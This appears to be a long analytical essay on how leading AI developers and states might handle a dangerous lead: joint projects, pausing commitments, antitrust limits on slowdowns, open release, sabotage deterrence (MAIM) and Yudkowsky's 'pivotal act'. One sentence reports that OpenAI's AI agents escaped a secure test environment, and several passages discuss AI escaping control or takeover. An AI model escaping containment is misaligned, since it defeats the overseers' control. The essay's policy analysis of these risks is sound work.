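A country that expects to win has a reason to stay out of a joint project. Suppose, with invented figures, that it thinks it has a 70% chance of winning a race, but that a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, compared with 5% for a joint project. If sole control of AGI is worth 1 to it, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. It should join if its place in the project is worth more than 0.56 / 0.95, or about 0.59. If it thinks racing is no more dangerous than cooperating, its place has to be worth more than 0.7. A leader's willingness to share therefore depends heavily on how dangerous it believes the race to be. The US president called the warnings hoaxes in September, which was not encouraging.

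Forethought and Belfield also say the allies could contribute money, researchers, electricity and chipmaking equipment. The allies could also pressure the United States to join. The Netherlands might stop selling ASML's machines to American chipmakers, or countries in the supply chain might threaten to sell to China instead. The weaker countries would then be coercing the leader, which happens in few other plans. Forethought thinks the threats would not have to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by joining. Belfield doubts that the allies could go far without the United States, since Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on it for defense.

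The leading company would have less to fear than the leading country. Forethought's project would hire existing developers, so the company with the best model would be the natural choice and might get far more computing power than it could afford alone. The companies in second and third place would have to stop training frontier models or work under a competitor's direction. They would have little reason to agree, so their governments would have to compel them.

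## Giving up the lead by choice: joint slowdowns and wide release

A leader can also shrink its own lead without joining a project or waiting for a government order. It can slow down, alone or with its rivals, or give its technology away so that nobody has a decisive advantage. The heads of several leading companies have endorsed one or the other. Neither requires the leader to coerce a rival, but a joint slowdown leaves open what to do about developers that refuse to take part.

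### OpenAI's speed limit of 2023

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, offers two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier AI capability.

An agency similar to the IAEA would enforce the limit. It would have authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers deploy them. Tracking computing power and electricity use would help it find these projects. Companies could start by voluntarily following the rules such an agency might later set, and individual countries could then make those rules law. Companies and open-source developers working below the threshold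 would need no licenses or audits.

The leader would gradually lose its lead under a limit on the frontier, because developers behind it could still work at full speed. At METR's rate of one doubling in time horizon every 3.6 months, a follower seven months behind is about two doublings short. If the limit allowed the frontier only one doubling every 7.2 months and the follower kept its old pace, it would catch up in 14 months. If the limit instead applied to each developer's own growth, the gap would stay at two doublings, but the slower pace would increase the follower's lag from seven months to 14, so followers would have little reason to sign.

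The three founders did not say how anyone would measure a year's growth in capability, or what the agency would do to a government that turned its inspectors away. An agency with authority over any project above the threshold would sometimes have to act against states that had never agreed to it, so the governments backing the agency would have to coerce those states. The founders rejected stopping superintelligence altogether, partly because they thought it would take something like a global surveillance regime. A speed limit would need some of the same surveillance, although inspectors could concentrate on the largest data centers.

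### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a firmer promise to slow down alone. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective computing power, which also counts better methods, had grown fourfold. It aimed to have the tests trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective computing power at which it feared a model would become dangerous. Anthropic would stop training if a model triggered the warning before the safeguards were ready, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

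Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It could imagine substantially loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

As of May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provided that the company might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

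Every developer can reason the same way. In the earlier example of ten developers with a 5% risk each, any one of them raises the total from 37% to 40%. If all ten go ahead because their own share looks small, the total stays at 40%.

### Why Anthropic dropped it in February 2026

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise with a conditional one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

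Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons for the change. One was that its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also said that the US government had done little about AI safety, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for future models alone, since a RAND report had called security against the most capable spy agencies "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

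In the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In February, "highly capable" meant roughly that the model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic also promises to delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

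Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety probably does not bind it at the end of 2026. METR estimates that progress has roughly doubled in speed, so Anthropic's models may be close to or past the capability threshold. But OpenAI is only three or four months behind on paid freelance work, so Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that nobody will soon match it. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant lead" in months.

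Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. In Anthropic's defense, the policy had always included a procedure for changing it, and a company that admits it wouldn't keep a promise is at least being honest. But a promise to pause is useful mainly because it holds when pausing becomes difficult. Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen".

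In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover. Any company is free to pause, so rivals can learn very little from this about what Anthropic will do.

### When a leader can afford to pause alone

Whether a leader that pauses alone keeps its lead depends mostly on what the rival does during the pause. A leader that is L months ahead and pauses for P months will then be L − sP − C months ahead, where s is the rival's speed during the pause compared with its usual speed, and C is the number of months the rival saves by copying the leader's work. The table shows the lead that remains after a three-month pause. Seven months is roughly the largest lead the best closed models have over open-weight ones in cybersecurity,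 and three months is close to Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

| What the rival does during the pause | Leader starts 7 months ahead | Leader starts 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses too | 7 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| Works at its usual speed | 4 months ahead | Level |
| Works 50% faster | 2.5 months ahead | 1.5 months behind |
| Works at its usual speed and copies two months of progress | 2 months ahead | 2 months behind |
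| Works 50% faster and copies two months of progress | 0.5 months ahead | 3.5 months behind |

If the leader wants to keep a lead of at least M months, it can pause for at most (L − C − M)/s months, where L is its current lead in months, C is the months of progress the rival copies, and s is the rival's speed relative to its usual pace. A leader seven months ahead that insists on keeping two can pause for five months if the rival carries on as usual, but for only two if the rival works 50% faster and copies two months of progress. With the same two-month minimum, a leader three months ahead can pause for one month at best. Good security allows a longer pause by reducing C, and denying the rival chips should reduce s.

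Anthropic could be seven months ahead of every Chinese company in some field and still have no room to pause if OpenAI were one month behind. A pause might also ease the pressure on the rival and prompt it to slow down, in which case the leader would lose less than the table shows. Leaders can only guess at this in advance, so most of them would rather have an agreement.

### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos

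In January 2026, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis discussed the pace of AI at Davos. Amodei thought his prediction from a year earlier, that AI would reach the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields in 2026 or 2027, would not be far off. Hassabis still saw a 50% chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei said something could go wrong "if we're all racing" so fast that there are no guardrails.

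Amodei would have preferred Hassabis's slower timeline, but he said they didn't slow down to match it because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (quoted in The AI Daily Brief). He added that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the pace would be a matter between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out. Hassabis agreed that a somewhat slower pace might be better for society but said it would take coordination.

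This relies on withholding chips from China instead of getting its agreement to slow down. If every American developer stopped for three months, their leads over one another would not change, but a Chinese company three months behind, as Moonshot was in December, would catch up. Withholding chips would slow China's progress and give the American companies room to slow down too. Amodei's version also leaves out OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, any of which could take the lead while he and Hassabis waited.

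### Support for a joint slowdown in 2026

That month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped. His position changed over the summer. Fortune (2026) reported on July 29 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everybody held back.

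By September Pachocki thought no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace" until developers agreed on shared safety standards. A few days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

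Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. He wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also called for independent auditors. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed that day (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*).

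The executives agreed on a direction, but they did not announce a speed, a start date or a way to check one another. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models in November. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies ignored their own advice, since both might otherwise have moved even faster.

### The antitrust problem

A specific agreement between the companies might have been illegal under antitrust law. Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated safety discussions between the companies or at least enabled them. To enable them, the government would not need to take part, but it would have to issue a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but did not think the companies needed an exemption or new legislation before they began.

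They may have had different conversations in mind. Companies can probably share ways to test for dangerous abilities without much legal risk, and three are planning a standards body based on Hassabis's watchdog. An agreement on how fast to improve their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would make buildings and bridges unsafe.

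Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly on September 12, and that the July statement was an earlier step. They accuse the companies of trying to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports their claim that slower progress makes the subscriptions worth less.

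The subscribers will have to prove there was an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay, but that does not mean they promised him or one another anything. Competitors are also allowed to jointly ask the government for regulation, which the subscribers say they do not oppose. The suit could still discourage the companies from going further, because a written schedule for slowing down would be the best evidence against them.

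The subscribers also have no objection to a company that slows down on its own. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was doing this, pausing training for a second time after its AI agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. Antitrust law therefore allows a company to pause alone, which leaders say they can't risk, but the joint pause they want might violate it. A waiver would remove that legal risk, but President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies.

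### Musk, Sutskever and the original case for openness

Other leaders would respond to a dangerous lead by spreading the technology. Musk and Altman argued for this when they announced OpenAI in December 2015. Musk said the best defense against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no individual or small group would have superpowers that others lacked. Altman expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor.

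As early as January 2016, their co-founder Sutskever told the others in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that everybody should benefit from the results, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk agreed. By 2023 Sutskever was saying publicly that the original openness had been a mistake, because it made no sense to give away something so potent. OpenAI now lists democratization among its principles but does not release the weights of its best models.

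Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to build superintelligence before selling anything. By a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he had moved toward releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to prepare for something they haven't seen. He also thought it would help to cap the power of the strongest systems, though he did not know how. He seems to have published no plan for what his company would do about its rivals if it built superintelligence first.

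Musk doesn't seem to have published one either. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a few months later he launched a competing company, xAI. It has released the weights of some of its models, but late. For example, it released Grok 2.5's weights in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4.

A delay of this kind limits a lead to about the length of the delay, provided rivals can run and build on the weights. A developer that publishes every model 12 months after finishing it could still have a year's head start.

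### Zuckerberg's argument for open release

Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, made the fullest case for open release in a July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared AI to operating systems, where the free Linux eventually displaced most of its closed competitors, and argued that wide access would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He openly acknowledged that open release also served Meta's interests. Meta does not depend on selling access to its models, and Zuckerberg did not want to rely on a rival's closed technology, as he had long had to rely on Apple's.

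Zuckerberg argued that a balance of power would provide safety, because if everybody has similar models, governments and large companies can use their much greater computing power to check small groups of criminals. He thought closed models would not keep the technology from China, whose spies could steal weights that fit on a portable drive. In his view, the United States would do better to build a strong open ecosystem and stay slightly ahead than to hope for a lead of many years. Amodei's entente assumes, by contrast, that withholding the technology can keep rivals behind.

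In July 2025 Zuckerberg published another short essay, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wanted to give each person a superintelligent assistant that would pursue that person's goals, and he contrasted this with companies that would direct superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work. But he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Spreading the technology could now mean giving people access to an assistant that ran on Meta's computers.

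Meta has since moved in that direction, keeping the weights private when it released Muse Spark in April 2026, though it said it hoped to open later versions. In December the best American open-weight model was Amazon's. People who use a closed assistant don't control it, because the company can change it, monitor it or switch it off. If Meta's assistant became much better than its competitors', Meta would have the kind of advantage that Zuckerberg warned about in 2024, and he has not said what the company would do with it.

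### Liang Wenfeng and Chinese open models

Chinese companies now publish the best open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, explained his reasons for publishing to the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024. He thought secrecy gave only a temporary advantage when a technology was changing so fast, and that even OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He expected DeepSeek's lasting strength to be its team and what the team learned. He thought DeepSeek lost little by publishing, and that doing so helped attract talented people, who are proud when others build on their work. He said DeepSeek would not become closed-source.

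Liang was speaking for a company that was behind, and such a company loses less by publishing than one that is ahead. He named the American ban on advanced chips as his main problem. He described AGI as DeepSeek's goal but gave no plan for what it should do if it got there first, and he seems to have published none since. The Chinese government could also overrule him, and it would have an obvious reason to stop DeepSeek from giving away a model that officials considered decisive.

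### More developers who could make a fatal mistake

The main objection to wide release is that it multiplies the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. If 100 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one of them would is 63%. A careful developer cannot protect the public from what others do with its model, because they can remove the safeguards. Anthropic noted in 2023 that removing them would almost certainly cost less than 1% of the cost of training the model, and that a dangerous model might be unable to pass its safety tests if the weights were public. The release is also permanent. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every user within hours in June 2026, but nobody can do that with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

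Defenders of open release reply that concentrated power is also a danger, and that safety tests don't detect it. A closed model may do exactly what its owner wants and still help the owner take over a country. If many people have comparable AI, an aspiring dictator has to overcome all of them. Amodei partly agrees, because he thinks a country can defend itself against powerful AI only with similar AI of its own.

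Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument is most convincing for cybersecurity, where defenders gain a lot from outnumbering attackers, and least convincing for biology, where they gain much less. A thousand programmers with good AI can find and fix software flaws faster than a few criminals can exploit them. But an attacker with an engineered virus needs to succeed only once, and stopping the outbreak takes vaccines, factories and time.

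Open weights also spread power less evenly than they seem to, because a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of the same model. Zuckerberg's argument relies on this inequality, because he expects large institutions to restrain small ones, but it also lets whoever owns the most chips keep much of their advantage after the release.

The dispute depends largely on how much computing power a catastrophe would take. If only a developer with an enormous data center could build something uncontrollable, publishing today's weights would add few dangerous developers, and the case for sharing power would be strong. If a small group could do irreversible harm with a downloaded model and a few rented chips, each release would add thousands of dangerous developers. Developers can reduce the danger from small groups by giving defenders a model some months before publishing its weights. The leader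 would then have to decide who counts as a defender, and it would still control access to the technology during those months.

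## Plans that name sabotage or force

Others may try to stop a leading developer that neither slows down nor shares its technology. Most AI executives say little about attacking a rival's project, but a few people in or close to the industry have discussed it openly. The best-known proposal of this kind targets the developer in the lead.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that no major power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and is now Meta's AI chief. The three expect that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance would meet "preventive sabotage by rivals", and that the prospect of losing its project would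 deter each state from trying. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The reasoning is that whoever had a monopoly on superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might make other countries' nuclear deterrents useless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Even America's allies would have reason to worry, because the developer might lose control of the system. Rivals also have the means to interfere, since frontier AI needs data centers too large to hide and most companies' security is lax.

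Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to attack data centers. He treats these incentives as a danger the United States would face in pursuing victory, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think they are a reason not to pursue it.

A state would escalate in steps. It would begin by spying on the rival project and might then sabotage it covertly. If the project continued, the state could turn to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to hostilities that went beyond AI. The early steps give the target a chance to back down. They also let the attacker test whether a limited attack will work, which it may not know beforehand.

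The paper denies that it advocates attacks. It says states will threaten sabotage anyway, and recommends ways to make the threat less dangerous. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, separates the paper's forecast from its advice, and a reader can accept the first and reject the second. The forecast is that threats or attacks will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The advice is that the safest likely course is for the United States and China to advance slowly together while each can still disable the other's projects.

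Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on coercion at two levels. If the United States were ahead, China would threaten the American government, which would have to use its own laws to make OpenAI, Anthropic or Google stop. If China were ahead, the United States would threaten the Chinese government, which would have to stop its own developers. In Schelling's terms, the threat of an attack would be coercion, and an attack that destroyed a project outright would be brute force.

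*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the country seeking total dominance is the one acting coercively, and that its bid could count as an act of war. But a threat that makes a rival stop against its will is coercive even if it is made in self-defense, so the question is whether the threat is justified.

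International law gives these plans limited support. The UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense when an armed attack occurs, and many lawyers extend this to imminent attacks, but building a data center is neither an actual nor an imminent attack. When Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a future threat, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp what is at stake, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Unlike Iran, however, the United States and China both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

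### What the standoff would need to stay stable

For MAIM to work, each side has to see what the other is building, be able to disrupt it, and know roughly what would provoke an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends that governments discuss these thresholds and agree on ways to verify what data centers are doing, including tracking chips' locations and using AI to help with inspections. It also recommends putting data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and advises against protecting AI projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation.

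The last recommendation conflicts with most other plans for a lead. Aschenbrenner wants researchers in secure facilities, and Anthropic wants to stop Chinese companies from copying American models. Delaney concludes that people who favor MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to look inside. But a foreign government that can enter a company's systems to inspect them may also be able to steal its model. The paper's defenders see such theft as another way to reduce the leader's advantage. That may be true between two governments, but a stolen model could also end up with criminals.

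In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could judge a rival's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Outsiders can see chips and data centers but not new algorithms. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said it had surprised them. A government could also miss a rapid breakthrough, or mistake a large commercial cloud project for a bid to dominate.

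Even if spies are fairly accurate, their false alarms could easily outnumber their correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 of the projects they assess is a bid for dominance, and that they recognize 90% of the bids but mistake 5% of ordinary projects for bids. Out of 1,000 assessments, they would correctly report 18 bids and wrongly report 49 ordinary projects, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

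Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence has this problem. They are right that a frightened government might attack whether or not it had heard of MAIM. But if governments prepare for sabotage and come to see it as legitimate, they may be quicker to act on a false alarm. The proposal is an improvement only if inspections prevent more mistaken attacks than this readiness causes.

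Getting those inspections is difficult too. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that under MAIM states would use the threat of attack to demand transparency, but a state needs transparency to know when to threaten. It could instead threaten assets unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis expects states to resist that kind of blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage, which happens anyway, and hope that both sides later prefer inspections to guessing.

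The paper's main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does research and development with full autonomy and produces its own successors. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where a launch is unmistakable. AI developers can approach full automation in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. For example, METR estimates that progress has already roughly doubled in speed, mostly thanks to AI, yet nobody could name the day when a rival should have objected.

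The reply that deterrence can work without a precise line is fair for cyberattacks but less convincing for AI. The United States has indicated that it might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly how devastating the attack would have to be. Courts also enforce vague words such as "reasonable". But a country loses little by staying far from the line on cyberattacks, while AI companies that did the same could give up the most valuable commercial progress, so they would have a constant incentive to find out how close they could get.

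Rivals may also have too little time to react. Abecassis notes that some people expect a recursion to go too fast for rivals to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years. MIRI, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Inspectors could check that limit more easily, but it would also forbid much more, since the aim would be to prevent advanced AI altogether, which would also delay its benefits.

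### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman and his colleagues noted that a government loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

A simple model shows when this objection works. Suppose a government values a lasting balance of power at 0.5, sole control of superintelligence at 1, and a failed bid for that control at 0.2, because of the expense and the danger of war. If rivals have a probability q of stopping the bid, it is worth 1 − 0.8q on average, which beats the balance of power only if q is below about 63%. If a failed bid does little harm and is worth 0.45, rivals need about a 91% chance of stopping the bid to deter it. If a failed bid leaves the government no worse off than the balance of power, at 0.5, the government should try whenever it has any chance of winning.

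The threat therefore has to be either very reliable or very painful. Abecassis doubts that it is reliable, because developers can restart an interrupted training run from an earlier point and computing hardware is spread over many sites. He notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but this only slowed both down. He concludes that the attacker would have to threaten broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war.

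A delay could still matter to a leader with a small lead. If an attack set American developers back six months while Chinese developers, now about three months behind, kept their usual pace, China would end up about three months ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to attack. Unless the two sides reached an agreement first, sabotage would continue in both directions, much as it did in the war games.

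Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. A government that expects sabotage may avoid the riskiest methods or divert money from research to protection. If it also refuses every demand for openness, others will have better evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject some comparisons with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power has to survive a first strike and know who launched it before it can retaliate, but under MAIM the sabotage comes first, and the saboteur doesn't need to admit responsibility.

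Wildeford and Delaney point out that Chinese leaders could decide American dominance was the smaller risk if they thought American leaders might answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Washington could also choose to resist Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by hardening its data centers, hiding its progress and promising severe retaliation. That would keep an American victory possible, but Hendrycks and Khoja think it would take so much time and effort that the United States would lose ground in the race.

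Delaney later put numbers on the forecast, giving a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that a government should take the possibility of sabotage seriously without relying on it to keep the peace.

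Two of the researchers who wrote the RAND commentary have proposed ways to reduce the incentive to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and greater resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy also relies on resilience, which doesn't require anyone to judge how close the rival is. Resilience is less reassuring if superintelligence would overwhelm any defense, which is the assumption behind MAIM.

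### What a cautious leader would do about careless rivals

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky wrote about the problem from the leading company's perspective. He had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he later joined Anthropic, as Wiblin notes when introducing a 2025 interview with him. His essays are about what he calls the deployment problem, which is how and when to build and use powerful AI without knowing how safe it is or how close others are to building their own. He compares it to a race through a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the racers.

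Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma that could develop transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years for extra safety work before anyone else is likely to deploy a similar system. If Magma acts, its own AI might escape control, but if it waits, a less careful developer might deploy something worse. Karnofsky also imagines an organization called IAIA that monitors AI projects and could be anything from a private nonprofit to a treaty-backed international agency.

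Before its AI is safe and powerful enough to help, Magma's options are mostly cooperative. It can make deals with competitors, including mergers, or give them shares so that they profit if Magma succeeds. It can publish evidence of danger and methods for making AI safer while keeping secret the information that would mainly help others go faster. Some research would both make AI safer and help others go faster, so Karnofsky suggests sharing it only with careful developers. IAIA would endorse companies that followed good practice and could recommend penalties for those that did not.

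Once Magma has AI it can trust, it can use it to protect others by repairing software, detecting dangerous systems and doing more safety research. Karnofsky also expects safe AI throughout the economy to compete with unsafe AI for money and influence, leaving the unsafe systems fewer opportunities. Governments or companies might offer safe AI products only to countries that let IAIA monitor their projects. That would be a form of denial, much like the conditions in Amodei's coalition.

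Karnofsky reserves the strongest measures for when other developers will soon deploy powerful, unsafe AI unless governments step in, and even the best safe AI couldn't stop or contain the harm. He says IAIA, with help from Magma and other companies, should then clamp down on AI development or recommend that governments do so. As far as necessary and feasible, they could threaten to use powerful technologies to enforce the rules, and carry out the threat if they had to. His model is American efforts against nuclear proliferation, with methods ranging from sanctions to cyberwarfare and military attack.

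The second condition matters most, because it allows force only if defense fails. A rival that is merely careless, or that might overtake Magma, does not meet it. If Zuckerberg is right about how strong defenders with good AI are, few cybersecurity threats would meet it either, though some biological threats might.

Someone still has to decide whether both conditions hold. Magma would know the most about what AI can do but would also gain the most from stopping its competitors. Karnofsky recognizes that every company is tempted to think its own systems are safer than others'. He assumes for the sake of argument that Magma and IAIA are well-intentioned and trust each other, and he admits that governments might have to act on limited information. At the end of 2026, IAIA does not exist. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might do some of the monitoring but would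 have no authority to shut down a project.

Karnofsky's later views make the coercive options more important. By 2025, according to Wiblin's summary, he rejected the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma where they all want to slow down but feel forced to race. If some rivals are racing because they want to, they will refuse a deal to slow down even when everyone else accepts it. Persuasion and evidence might change their minds. If not, the remaining options are to defend against whatever they build or to have a government stop them.

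### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that the first developer of powerful, aligned AI would have to take some action that stopped everyone else from building unaligned AI. He calls such an action a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, defines it as one large act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

Yudkowsky argued in "AGI Ruin" in June 2022 that if one developer succeeds and does nothing further, another will destroy the world some months later. The developer can't persuade the others to stop, because too many want to continue, so it needs AI that can do what people can't work out for themselves. A mild intervention would not be enough, because preventing every other developer from building AGI takes enormous power, and an AI with that much power can't be safe simply by being too weak to do harm. His example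 of a sufficient intervention is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

The argument has a problem even if the developer means well. The developer's AI would have to carry out one of the most dangerous tasks imaginable soon after it was built, with no chance to rehearse. If the developer was wrong about having solved alignment, it might cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

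Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) repeats his objection that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. If a laboratory intends to destroy other people's chips, its competitors will fear that it might wreck the world by mistake, and will hurry to act first with a plan of their own. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders. Its chief executive would then have to worry that those employees might turn the AI against the company for their own idea of the greater good.

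The earlier invented example of ten developers shows how much risk this could add. If fear of one laboratory's plan makes all ten hurry, and the risk from each rises from 5% to 6%, the total risk rises from 40% to 46%. To offset that increase, the laboratory would need at least a 13% chance of carrying out its pivotal act in time, even if success removed all the risk. It would need a higher chance if the act itself might go wrong.

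Critch still thinks humanity needs a change of this size, but he wants many governments and companies to make it in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and devices in many countries can disable hardware running rogue AI. No single institution would build all of it, so nobody would need to fear that one group was about to take over.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He had deliberately chosen a brutal example to be honest about how much force such plans involve. Another commenter asked what the system would do if it was in the United States and detected a rogue AI in China or Russia.

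Yudkowsky is right that spreading the work among many institutions doesn't remove the coercion. A country that refused to join would still face pressure, but from several governments rather than one company. However, governments have legal authority over companies in their own territory and can negotiate with each other about companies elsewhere, whereas a lab that destroyed its competitors' chips would have no authority to do so. Critch's objection to secret or unilateral plans holds even if nobody can find a good alternative, because the fear they create does harm either way.

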